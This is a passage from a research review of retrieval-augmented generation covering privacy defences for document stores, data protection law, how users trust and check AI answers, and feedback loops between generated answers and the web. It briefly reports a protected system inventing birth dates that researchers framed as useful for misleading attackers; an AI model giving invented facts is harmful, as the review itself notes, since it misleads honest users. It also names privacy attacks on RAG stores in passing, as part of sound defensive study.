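Epsilon (ε) limits how far the probabilities can differ, so a smaller epsilon gives stronger protection. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, adding or removing Dana's note can make any answer at most e (about 2.72) times as likely. An attacker who thinks there is a 50% chance that the note is in the store can become at most 73% sure after seeing one answer.

Delta (δ) allows a small exception to this limit. A system that published each document in full with probability 0.001 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. With 200,000 patient records, it would publish about 200. Delta therefore has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of documents.

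The limit weakens with every question. If the epsilons of separate answers are simply added, ten answers at ε = 1 total 10. The factor is then e^10, or about 22,000, and the attacker's 50% suspicion could rise above 99.99%. These are worst-case limits, and most answers reveal much less. But an assistant that answers thousands of questions a day would soon have no meaningful guarantee.

### How it works with retrieved documents

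One way to apply differential privacy is a noisy vote:

1. The system divides the documents into groups, for example 50.
2. For each group, the model proposes the next token of the answer from those documents alone.
3. The system counts the proposals, adds random noise to the counts and chooses a winner.
4. It repeats the process for each token.

Each document belongs to one group, so it can change only one vote, and the noise hides that change. If a clinic asks which side effects patients often report and 38 of 50 groups vote for "nausea", that word will almost certainly win whether or not any one patient's note is included. A complication that appears only in Dana's note gets one vote and is left out of the answer.

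Grislain found that differential privacy works best when many documents contain parts of the answer. It suits questions about patterns across many people, but would often lose a fact that appears in only one document, such as a new leave policy. An organisation could keep such policies in a separate store without this protection, since they contain little or no personal data.

The vote is also slow because the model runs once per group for every token. In tests by Yao and colleagues, it took 2.80 seconds per token, compared with 0.08 seconds for ordinary RAG.

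### Answering many questions

*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the privacy loss from repeated questions by giving each document its own privacy budget. A question draws on a document's budget only if the document passes a relevance threshold. When the budget runs out, the system stops retrieving that document.

Suppose 100 questions each use ε = 10. Simple addition gives a total of 1,000. If each document can be used for only one question, no document's total exceeds 10, however many questions people ask.

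The researchers tested sets of 100 to 400 questions with three models of up to 7 billion parameters. With a total ε of 10, their methods beat the same models without retrieval in most cases. When the ε for each question was simply added up, the older voting method needed a total above 1,000 to match them. The researchers also tried synthetic documents made with differential privacy, which often led to worse answers than no retrieval, even at ε = 200, probably because the method copied the general character of the collection but lost its facts.

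The weakness of separate budgets is that popular documents use theirs up. The researchers measured the share of retrieved documents that were among the 50 most relevant.

| Threshold | Natural Questions (separate subjects) | Trivia Questions (separate subjects) | MQuAKE (related questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every question | 78.8% | 72.2% | 17.6% |
| Adjusted to each question | 92.6% | 94.6% | 40.7% |

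Adjusting the threshold uses some of the privacy budget but wastes fewer documents. For related questions, most of the retrieved documents were still outside the top 50. Letting each document answer five questions improved the results but multiplied the total ε by five. Wu and colleagues suggest reusing earlier answers, which uses no more of the privacy budget because those answers already meet the guarantee. Without a measure like this, one person asking many questions could make a subject unsearchable for everyone else.

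A total ε of 10 still allows the factor of 22,000, so the formal guarantee is weak. The researchers therefore also ran a membership inference attack on a store of medical conversations. The protection lowered the probability that the attack ranks a stored document above an absent one from about 0.6 to about 0.5, the level of pure guessing. This is encouraging, but the attack had little success even without protection. The guarantee also covers only one document at a time, so if three documents describe Dana, the total ε for all three can reach 30.

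### Random projection

In 2026, Yao and colleagues proposed a much faster method that gives up the formal guarantee. The system multiplies every document and question embedding by the same secret matrix of random numbers, which can shorten each embedding from 2,048 numbers to 100. Distances between embeddings stay roughly the same, so the retriever still finds relevant text, but it may pick a close neighbour instead of the best match.

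The table shows results for European Court of Human Rights cases. The answer score, out of 100, measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Method | Answer score, Qwen3 4B | Leakage, Qwen3 4B | Answer score, Llama 3 1B | Leakage, Llama 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 97.3 | 21.3% | 97.2 | 37.9% |
| Noisy vote, ε = 1 | 88.4 | 2.8% | 1.7 | 1.8% |
| Noisy vote, ε = 10 | 93.5 | 2.9% | 42.4 | 2.1% |
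| Noisy vote, ε = 20 | 94.3 | 3.3% | 43.3 | 19.5% |
| Random projection | 95.4 | 2.1% | 66.7 | 2.2% |

Random projection did better than the vote with both models and ran as fast per token as ordinary RAG. But the smaller model lost 30 points with it, far more than the reported average loss of 7%. The leakage figures are also hard to interpret because the measure apparently counts some text that doesn't come from the store. In a related test, Llama 3 1B scored 32.8% for leakage without any documents.

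It is also unclear why the method protects so well. The generator still receives real, unaltered chunks, so retrieving a chunk similar to Dana's note could expose another employee instead. The researchers assumed that attackers see only the answers, and they did not test what someone could recover from stolen embeddings.

In one example, a user asked which of two film directors was born first. The protected system gave the right answer but invented both birth dates. Yao and colleagues treat the false dates as a benefit because they could mislead an attacker. They would mislead an honest user just as easily, and data protection law requires personal data to be accurate.

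### Filtering answers

An output filter checks the finished answer and removes private details before the user sees it. It can catch a phone number or a copied paragraph that earlier defences missed. It is much less likely to catch a paraphrase, and the IKEA attack uses paraphrases to get information out. A strict filter would also block harmless answers, such as the personnel office's phone number.

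A filter on the final answer can't stop leaks that happen earlier, such as when an agent types personal details into a search engine or the system saves them in a log. Bodea and colleagues describe methods that remove personal details from the user's question or split the question between several servers so that none receives all of it. They found little research on either approach.

### What data protection law requires

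In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in a RAG system. Its main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. EU institutions follow a similar regulation, supervised by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). In a notice about its own use of GPT@EC, an assistant with a RAG function, the EDPS (2026) names itself as controller for its staff's questions, the added documents and the use of the answers.

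An organisation that collects data for one purpose can't freely use them for another. The personnel office wrote Dana's note to administer leave, and making it searchable through a general assistant may be a new purpose. The DSK tells organisations to check this before they create embeddings, and to have a legal basis for creating and storing them. Employees who use the assistant for several purposes need a separate role for each, and must have the right one active before they search. The DSK also warns that a model may combine a retrieved record with something it learned about the same person in training, which could breach the purpose limit without showing in the answer.

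People have the right to ask what data an organisation holds about them. According to the DSK, this right covers the source documents, the index, the questions and the answers. The BayLfD considers embeddings to be personal data in most cases, because a similarity search can reveal what the original text was about. An organisation can answer for its own documents but may need the model provider's help with the rest. The BayLfD recommends securing that help by contract.

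A wrong entry in the retrieval store is easy to correct, but a false answer may come from somewhere else. The EDPS's *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025) describes an invented case in which a personnel chatbot gives false information about someone's employment history. The institution finds no error in its records and first replies that it can't correct anything. After the person sends the full conversation, it accepts the request and instructs the model not to repeat the statement. Such an instruction may be the only practical remedy, but the model may not follow it, just as it may not follow an instruction to keep a secret, so the institution would need to keep testing it.

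**Erasure.** The DSK notes that organisations can delete specific entries from the index and the source documents, and apply their usual retention periods to both. Dana's note may also exist in several other places.

| Copy | What deletion requires |
|---|---|
| Source file | Deleting the file itself, or the next indexing run may restore the note |
| Chunk and embedding | Removing both from the index, or the assistant can keep using the note |
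| Logs, conversation histories and saved answers | Finding text that repeats the note, or setting a short retention period |
| Masked or synthetic version | Deleting it if it could still identify Dana |
| Language model | Usually nothing, unless the organisation trained the model on the note |

In another invented case from the EDPS, an institution keeps chatbot conversations for 30 days and can tell a person who asks for older ones that it no longer has them. A short retention period limits the search for copies but also leaves less time to investigate an error. The EDPS requires institutions to test whether a RAG system leaks personal data from its document store. In the same test, an institution can check a deletion by asking the questions that used to bring up Dana's note.

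Using RAG doesn't make an unlawfully trained model lawful, although the DSK accepts that RAG can reduce some of the risks. An organisation that also trains the model on its personnel files may be unable to erase Dana's data from it.

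## Do people check the answers, and do the answers change their minds?

Few people open the sources that an AI search product cites, so readers catch few errors by checking citations. In experiments, references made readers slightly more trusting even when one of the links was broken or irrelevant. One-sided summaries shifted readers' attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Researchers know much less about whether such shifts last, or whether months of using AI answers make people worse at searching and judging for themselves.

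### How often do people open the sources?

The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when there was a summary and 15% when there was none. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% of visits without one.

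Pew reran the searches in April to see what each page had contained, and recorded only the first three sources in each summary, so it may have missed a few clicks. The comparison between pages also doesn't establish causation, because Google showed a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word, and someone with a simple question may need to click less anyway. Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land.

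Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. They recruited 1,065 US Chrome users, who installed an extension for two weeks in early 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for one group, while for another it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. The table shows clicks to outside websites, excluding advertisements.

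| Measure | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, all searches that triggered an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of those searches with no click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Clicks per search, overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Clicks per search, no overview triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The overviews cut clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches without a click by a third. Agarwal and Sen later revised these figures to 39.8% and 34.5%. The last row is a useful check because those pages had no overviews for the extension to hide, and the two groups behaved almost identically. The overviews made no difference when they appeared lower on the page, but Google chose where to put them, so those searches may have differed in other ways.

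People who saw overviews were no happier with Google than people who didn't. Both groups gave it about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding things, and over 95% either noticed no change or were unsure. Overviews may still be useful. The survey asked about two weeks of searching as a whole, and overviews appeared in only about 42% of searches, so people may not have noticed a few seconds saved on some of them. The researchers also didn't test whether either group got more accurate information.

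A third group had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for everything. They clicked less than people using ordinary Google (0.36 clicks per search compared with 0.52) and were less satisfied. But many of them dropped out or installed other extensions to avoid AI Mode, so Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

Citations inside overviews accounted for about 8% of clicks in the experiment, which fits Pew's finding that people rarely use them. Readers who don't click may have compared the answer with the results below or already known the subject, so a missing click doesn't mean that they believed it. But readers who never open the cited page can't see whether it supports the claim, and in the audit of trending searches, up to 11% of claims weren't supported by the pages they cited.

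### References and trust

References can make an answer look more reliable even if nobody opens them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this with 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024. Participants read answers from Google's AI search to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The text was the same for everyone, but the researchers varied the label and the features around it.

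One group saw answers labeled as written by AI. Another saw the same text formatted as an ordinary Google result and was told that AI had not written it. Other groups saw the AI label plus one other feature. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, completeness, trustworthiness and bias, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. The table compares each group with the one that saw only the AI label.

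| Version | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search label and format | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI label with references | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI label with uncertainty marking | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| AI label with an explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| AI label with ratings from other users | +0.02 | +0.02 |

On average, people trusted the text slightly less when they believed AI had written it, but this difference was no longer statistically significant in one of the researchers' checks. The reluctance to share AI answers and the effect of references both remained significant in that check, although the effect of references was small, at 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. References had more influence on people without a college degree.

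Li and Aral then replaced one reference in seven of the nine answers, using a broken link in five and a working link to an irrelevant page in two. They left out the other two answers because Google's own version already contained errors. Participants gave answers with a bad link almost the same trust score as answers with only valid links. The difference of 0.02 could easily be chance. People who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each answer and clicked slightly more, but the researchers found no sign that they noticed the bad links.

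The result supports a narrower claim than the researchers' statement that references raise trust even when AI has invented them. Each altered answer kept its other links, and its text didn't change. Readers might notice if every reference were false, and they might check more carefully before choosing a medicine than they did in a paid survey.

Still, the two findings imply that citations are a weak safeguard for ordinary readers. Suppose 1,000 people see an answer with a bad link. At Pew's rate, about ten would open any of its sources, and some of those would pick a valid one. The rest would see only that the answer has references, which tends to make people a little more trusting. Citations still help auditors and the few readers who check them. To protect everyone else, the company would need to test the links and compare the claims with the cited pages before showing the answer.

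### Do one-sided summaries change attitudes?

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Yiwei Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary written by GPT-4o, which was told to cover only the benefits or only the harms. A control group saw the same results with no summary.

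Participants then rated their attitude to the product or practice, how likely they were to use it, and how much they supported a related policy. The table shows how far the average rating moved towards the summary's position, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Policy support | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

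A shift of 0.25, or about 0.4 points on the six-point attitude scale, would put the average person who read a summary of benefits at about the 60th percentile of the control group. Intentions and policy support changed reliably only after people read summaries of harms. However, a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two kinds of summary, so it is too early to conclude that only summaries of harms persuade people.

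Everything in the summaries was already on the page. People changed their attitudes because the summary selected and repeated one side's arguments, even though the other side's appeared just below. This matters for the remedies discussed earlier because a system can retrieve a balanced set of documents and still write a one-sided answer from them. An answer that drops its sources' hedging could have a similar effect, though this experiment didn't test that.

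The researchers did not test a summary written by a human, so the effect may have little to do with AI. They also tested only summaries that were deliberately one-sided. An ordinary overview that mentions both benefits and risks would probably change people's minds less.

Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who said they knew little about the subject and on those who generally trusted AI. The first result makes sense, since arguments are more likely to change someone's mind if that person hasn't heard them before. But participants rated their knowledge after reading the page, so the page may have influenced their ratings.

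A mock page also leaves out much of what happens in a real search. Participants had not chosen the question, the links didn't work and the website addresses were invented. The effect in ordinary use could therefore be smaller or larger. Someone who really wanted to know whether raw milk is safe might ignore the summary and open a health agency's page, or might meet the same one-sided claim in several searches and become more convinced each time.

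Participants also answered right after seeing the page, and half of them finished the study in under five minutes. The results can't show whether their attitudes were still different the next day, or whether anyone bought raw milk as a result.

### Questions that invite agreement

The way people ask a question can also make the answer one-sided. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 people to research a controversial policy, such as student debt forgiveness, and write a short essay. Participants used a conventional search engine, a RAG chatbot or the same chatbot with references. All three systems searched the same 47 documents on each topic, split roughly evenly between the two sides.

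In conversational search, people's queries leaned further towards what they already believed. For example, an opponent of debt forgiveness might type "student debt forgiveness" into a search engine but ask a chatbot, "Why is it unfair to people who already paid?" The chatbot's retriever would then probably return passages that agree with the user, even if the documents it searched were balanced.

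In a second experiment with 213 people, the researchers had the chatbot express an opinion. Users' questions became even more biased when that opinion matched their own. Both experiments were fairly small, with fewer than 40 people per system on average in the first, and they used language models from before 2024. But the bias seems to come from how users phrase their questions, which better models would not necessarily change. A system could counter this bias by retrieving a fixed mix of viewpoints for every controversial question, as Yang, Dong and colleagues did.

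### Do people learn less from answers than from links?

In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun report seven experiments with 10,462 people. Participants who learned about a topic from AI summaries reported shallower knowledge than those who used web search, even when the core facts were the same. Melumad and Yun argue that web searchers learn through the work of finding sources and putting the information together themselves.

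In one experiment, 1,501 evaluators rated advice that participants had written after doing research. The evaluators did not know how each writer had done the research, but they found the advice based on AI summaries less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET (2025).

Melumad writes that participants who received a summary with live web links were not motivated to look further, which fits the low click rates in real searches. But PsyPost notes that their pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. People might work harder if they needed the knowledge for an exam or a decision of their own.

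In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people who studied a topic with Google did better than those who used ChatGPT on a question that required applying knowledge. The share who interpreted a nutrition label correctly went from 64% before studying to 57% after in the ChatGPT group, and from 62% to 95% in the Google group. The percentages are consistent with groups of only about 14 and 21 people, and this question showed one of the largest differences, so the true gap is probably smaller. An earlier experiment, *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024), also found that AI answers reduced students' mental effort but led to less depth.

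Findings on AI in education are more positive. *The calculator analogy*, a paper on the intellectual habits that AI users need, cites four large reviews from 2025 that link language models to moderate or large gains in achievement. Effects on students' autonomy were smaller and less consistent. A teacher who uses AI in a lesson can require students to think about its answers, whereas a search page doesn't.

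The measured effect of AI also depends on whether people can use it during the test. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews experiments that tested students without AI after some had used it. In one with 275 participants, the two groups that used AI did better on an exercise than the control group, which did not use it. On a supervised test without AI, their scores differed from the control group's by −0.07 and −0.01 standard deviations, so using AI had neither improved nor noticeably harmed their learning.

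### Use, reliance, over-reliance and dependence

The employee who asks about parental leave can illustrate four things that public debate often mixes up.

| Term | Example | What a study has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Use | She asks the assistant how much leave she gets | How often people use the product |
| Reliance | She plans her leave around the answer | Whether the answer changes people's decisions |
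| Over-reliance | She accepts "12 weeks" although the policy says 16 | How often people follow wrong answers |
| Dependence | After a year, she struggles to find and compare policies without the assistant | Performance without AI, before and after long use |

Relying on an assistant can be sensible, and it would have worked for her if the assistant had found the new policy. The click data measure use and a little of how people check answers, but they don't show whether people follow wrong answers.

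Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured over-reliance directly. Doctors and members of the public each worked through 30 problems. They first gave their own answer, then saw a suggestion from a simulated AI and could change their mind. The researchers looked only at cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first:

over-reliance = wrong suggestions accepted / all wrong suggestions

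under-reliance = correct suggestions rejected / all correct suggestions

After each problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Both high and low trust led to mistakes, so the aim is for trust to match the system's accuracy.

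There is much less evidence on dependence. Testing people without AI is the right way to measure it, but most of the experiments described here lasted a single session. In one pair of experiments in the 2026 review, Chinese physics students received AI feedback on their homework for five weeks, which is still short compared with years of daily use. *The calculator analogy* notes that there are no studies yet of the long-term effects of language models. To find out whether AI search weakens people's ability to research a question, researchers would have to follow users and a comparison group for months and regularly test both groups without AI.

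### Which design changes help?

A warning can prevent some errors and cause others. Suppose a doctor initially disagrees with an AI in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 70 of them and wrong in 30. If a warning cut the share of wrong suggestions the doctor accepts (over-reliance) from 30% to 10%, it would prevent six errors. If it also raised the share of correct suggestions the doctor rejects (under-reliance) from 40% to 50%, it would cause seven. The warning would look successful in a test that measured only over-reliance, even though it caused one more error than it prevented.

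To mark uncertainty, Li and Aral highlighted statements in green when Google's search had found similar content, and in orange when it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colours and others only orange. Trust fell by 0.16 on average. It was 0.34 lower for answers with only orange than for those with both, so the orange-only answers account for most of the drop.

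This may be harmful or helpful. Participants rated each answer as a whole, so the results can't show whether they doubted only the orange statements, as they should have, or the supported ones too. They spent less time on highlighted answers, which suggests the colours did not prompt them to investigate. In a better test, people would judge true and false statements separately.

**Explanations of the technology.** One group in the same experiment read a short text about the strengths and weaknesses of AI search. The text had no effect on trust overall but raised it among people who had never used generative AI. It mentioned possible errors but claimed that Google's safeguards significantly reduced them, which may have reassured newcomers more than it warned them.

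Srinivasan and Thomason gave people extra reasons to accept the AI's suggestion when their trust in the AI was low, and reasons why the suggestion might be wrong when their trust was high. In the best case, this reduced inappropriate reliance by 38% and improved decision accuracy by 20%. The studies were small, with 20 doctors or 30 members of the public per condition.

A search company would find this difficult to copy. The researchers asked people how much they trusted the AI after every problem, and their attempts to infer trust from behaviour alone were not accurate enough. Showing everyone reasons to doubt an answer could make people who already distrust AI reject even more correct answers.

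Making people wait before they accepted a suggestion reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance. A compulsory pause might be worthwhile before someone acts on a drug dose, but it would be irritating for a question about a film. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* favours having students use AI to clarify a problem or draft an answer, then confirm the facts with a search engine. This brings back the comparison of sources, but only for people willing to do the search.

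In an experiment by Yiwei Xu and colleagues, a balanced list of results did not cancel out the effect of one-sided summaries, so the opposing view probably has to be in the answer itself. Even then it may not reach everyone, since Sharma and colleagues note that earlier designs for showing people different viewpoints often worked only for people already open to them. On questions with a clear factual answer, adding an opposing view would create false balance.

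**Moving the summary down the page.** Summaries in the middle of the mock page changed attitudes less than those at the top, but their effects on intentions and policy support did not differ significantly. In Agarwal and Sen's data, overviews reduced clicks only when they were at the top. Moving summaries down might therefore reduce the influence of misleading ones and encourage people to open sources. It would also make correct summaries slower to find, and Google would have to vary the position at random to learn whether the benefit outweighs the delay.

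## What do generated answers do to the web they draw on?

Generated answers reduce visits to some of the websites they draw on, and AI search products already cite many AI-written pages. In simulations, a model that retrieves articles based on its own earlier answers soon gives almost the same answer every time. Nobody has yet shown this happening on the open web, and for now retrieval seems to make models' answers more varied.

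### Models that retrieve their own answers

Suppose a blogger asks ChatGPT to name the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site, and turns the answer into an article. The next time someone asks the question, ChatGPT may retrieve that article. Each answer includes only some of the names in the original sources. If a streamer appears in 20% of answers, there is an 11% chance that ten articles, each based on a different answer, all omit that streamer. If those articles then replace the original sources, the model can name the streamer only from its training.

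Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated this loop. They started with pages that ChatGPT or Google AI Overviews had cited in January 2026, then repeated three steps:

1. The model answers the question ten times from the current sources.
2. It expands one or more of these answers into online articles, with an instruction not to change the answer.
3. The articles join or replace the sources for the next round.

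The study used two kinds of question. Comparison questions ask about named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and counted as collapsed when all ten answers in a round listed exactly the same names. Broader questions, such as how to improve a personal brand, counted as collapsed when GPT-5.2 classified every sampled pair of answers as paraphrases. The table shows the share of questions that had collapsed with GPT-5.2 Chat in the first and last rounds.

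| Simulation | What happens to the sources | Rounds | Comparison questions | Broader questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | New articles replace every source in each round | 10 | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One | One new article replaces one original page in each round | 20 | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Search | One new article joins a growing pool, and the system retrieves ten chunks from it | 30 | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

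Across models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and 1,019 questions, 79.6% of 1,528 runs ended in collapse. Only about 8% had met the definition of collapse in the first round.

For the Twitch question, GPT-5.2's first ten answers all named Kai Cenat, and two named Squeezie. After five rounds of Replace One, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. xQc had gone from half of the answers to all of them, while Ninja, a frequent choice at first, had disappeared. Across nine separate runs, the final answers named different streamers each time, so chance plays a large part. In a control run without self-written articles, the answers varied only as much as usual, so repeating the question does not cause the collapse.

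A single self-written article can have a large effect. In the second round of Replace One, the model cited self-written articles at a rate of 38.9%, compared with 7.4% for human-written pages and 9.4% for original pages that a detector classed as AI-written. Among sources that GPT-5.2 rated 5 out of 5 for directness, organisation and relevance, the rates were 38.2% for self-written articles and 13.3% for original pages.

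The model may favour its own style, but it may also favour its own conclusions, since each article gives the model's complete answer to that question. Druck and Smith could not separate these explanations because they did not test articles that were written by a different model or reached a different answer.

The simulations make collapse more likely than it would be on the web. All new articles come from the model, and in Replace All and Replace One the system always retrieves them. Search removes the second assumption but still adds no new human writing. Real bloggers use different models, add their own opinions and rarely answer exactly the same question. Druck and Smith work for Graphite Growth, a marketing firm with its own tool for tracking prompts, so their employer has a commercial interest in how AI products choose what to mention. The results show that feedback can narrow answers,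 but they don't predict how often it will.

### When AI-written pages fill the search results

The source of the retrieved pages can change even when answers remain accurate. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), who work for the South Korean search company NAVER, started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions. They then added up to 20 AI-written pages per question, one at a time.

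In one test, GPT-5-nano combined the original pages into articles with keywords chosen to help the articles rank well. In the other, it wrote clickbait and replaced facts with plausible errors. The researchers compared a standard keyword ranker, BM25, with a ranker based on GPT-5-nano. The table shows the results when AI-written pages made up 67% of the collection.

| Measure | Keyword ranker | Language-model ranker |
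|---|---|---|
| Well-made articles, share of top ten results | 81% | 80% |
| Answer accuracy, before and after adding them | 68.2% → 67.7% | 68.4% → 70.2% |
| Misleading articles, share of top ten results | 19% | 0.1% |
| Answer accuracy, before and after adding them | 68.2% → 65.6% | 68.4% → 67.9% |

An operator who monitored only accuracy would not notice that AI had written four-fifths of the retrieved pages. But the rankers may have had good reason to choose those pages, since about 67% of the well-made AI articles were factually correct, compared with 52% of the original pages. Yu and colleagues describe a collapse in source diversity, but they measured how many pages AI had written, not how many different facts or views those pages contained.

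The language-model ranker kept out nearly all the misleading articles, but it needs much more computing than keyword search. The keyword ranker let more through, but the generator cited almost none of them. GPT-5-nano is a small model, and more convincing falsehoods might get past both the ranker and the generator.

### Why some retrievers favour machine-written text

Source bias is a retriever's tendency to rank machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning. It could speed up the feedback loop between generated answers and the web, because an AI rewrite of an article could outrank the original.

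Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested whether this bias is built into retrievers that use embeddings. They mixed human-written passages with rewrites by the language model Llama 2, then compared how well each retriever ranked the two versions:

relative gap = (H − M) / ((H + M) / 2) × 100%

H measures how often the relevant human-written passage came first, and M measures the same for the machine-written one. A positive gap means the retriever favours human text. The table shows how the gap changed when one retriever, Contriever, was trained in different ways.

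| Training | Scientific claims | Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|
| General text only | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| Plus MS MARCO, a widely used set of search questions and web passages | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| Plus human-written passages from the collection being tested | −16.5 | +96.4 |
| Plus machine rewrites of those passages | −57.1 | −49.7 |

Contriever initially tended to rank human text above machine text, and training on MS MARCO reversed this. After the same training, four retrievers tested on two collections tended to rank machine text higher in seven of eight cases. Some of them also became much worse at finding relevant passages, so Contriever provides the clearest evidence. Training on machine-written text had a similar effect, which suggests that retrievers could become more biased as developers train them on a web with more AI-written pages.

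An earlier explanation was that machine-written text is more predictable and retrievers wrongly score predictable text as more relevant. Xion and Nejdl found that the more predictable passage received the higher score only about half the time, as expected by chance. It remains unclear why MS MARCO has this effect, since its passages are human-written.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, 2026) found that keyword retrievers favour documents whose vocabulary matches the query, with no fixed preference for human or machine text. The retrievers favoured human text for human queries and machine text for queries rephrased by GPT-4. As AI agents write more of the web's search queries, keyword search could come to favour machine-written pages.

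### How far has the loop started?

AI search products already retrieve a substantial amount of AI-written text. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four products 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They collected readable text from 19,154 of the 26,266 pages cited and checked it with Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classed about 16% of the pages as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figure is probably too low because it is a share of all the pages ChatGPT cited, including those the researchers could not read.

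Druck and Smith got much higher figures for ChatGPT, 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. They used another detector, GPTZero, and counted pages with a mix of human and AI writing. Their questions also mostly compared products, businesses and other named things, which attract marketing. For their broader questions, the share was 20.6% in January and 27.5% in June.

These audits confirm only part of the loop. An AI-written page may contain original reporting that a journalist asked a model to polish, or it may come from a different model than the one behind the product citing it. Neither audit identified pages based on the answers of the product that cited them, or measured whether answers were becoming more alike as a result. In one case that comes close to the loop, the products cited 28 AI-written pages from factually.co, a self-described AI-powered research tool, so they were using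 one AI system's answers as sources for their own.

### What happens to Wikipedia and other publishers?

The simulations would be more realistic if new human writing became scarce, and fewer visits to websites could contribute to that scarcity. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimated how many visits Wikipedia lost to Google's AI Overviews. Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, but had not made them a standard part of search in Germany or France by the end of that year. The researchers therefore used data from December 2023 to December 2024 to compare search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the German versions of the same articles, and made a similar comparison with French.

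After the launch, average monthly search visits to the English articles were 15.7% lower than before. But visits to the German versions also fell, by 10.8%, so AI Overviews cannot explain the whole drop. The estimate of their effect compares what remained in each language:

1 − (0.843 / 0.892) ≈ 0.055

English articles lost about 5.5% of their search visits relative to German articles and 4.8% relative to French ones. Together, these estimates imply about 100 million fewer visits a month.

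Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their search visits would have fallen by about 13%. The effect on searches that showed an overview would be larger, which fits the 38% drop in clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. A comparison with Japanese articles gave a loss of 16.5%, but it covers a shorter period and a less similar audience, so the researchers treat it only as support for there being a loss, not for how large it was.

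The method assumes that visits in the different languages would otherwise have changed at the same rate. The result holds if departures from this assumption after the launch are up to 35% or 40% as large as the largest one before it, which is not a wide margin. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the use of search referrals as a measure.

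The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to the Pew Research Center. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the foundation blames AI and warns that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors.

There is less evidence that people have stopped writing. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) found no significant change in the number of editors in most of the languages it studied. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's answers lost more views than articles that didn't, but the evidence for a drop in editing was weaker. Both studies end before Google launched AI Overviews, so they provide little evidence about the effects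 of AI search.

The effect also depends on how a site earns money and why people write for it. Wikipedia carries no advertising, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that losing the same number of visits would cost a publisher with advertising $0.9 million to $3.1 million a month. They also cite research that found comments on Reddit increased after AI Overviews launched, possibly because the overviews often link to the site. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, participation fell after ChatGPT launched.

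### Are shared narratives converging?

If many people learn about history or politics from a few similar models, they could end up sharing a narrower set of stories and ideas. Some of the strongest evidence of narrowing comes from models without retrieval. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked eight families of models for solutions to climate change and compared each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

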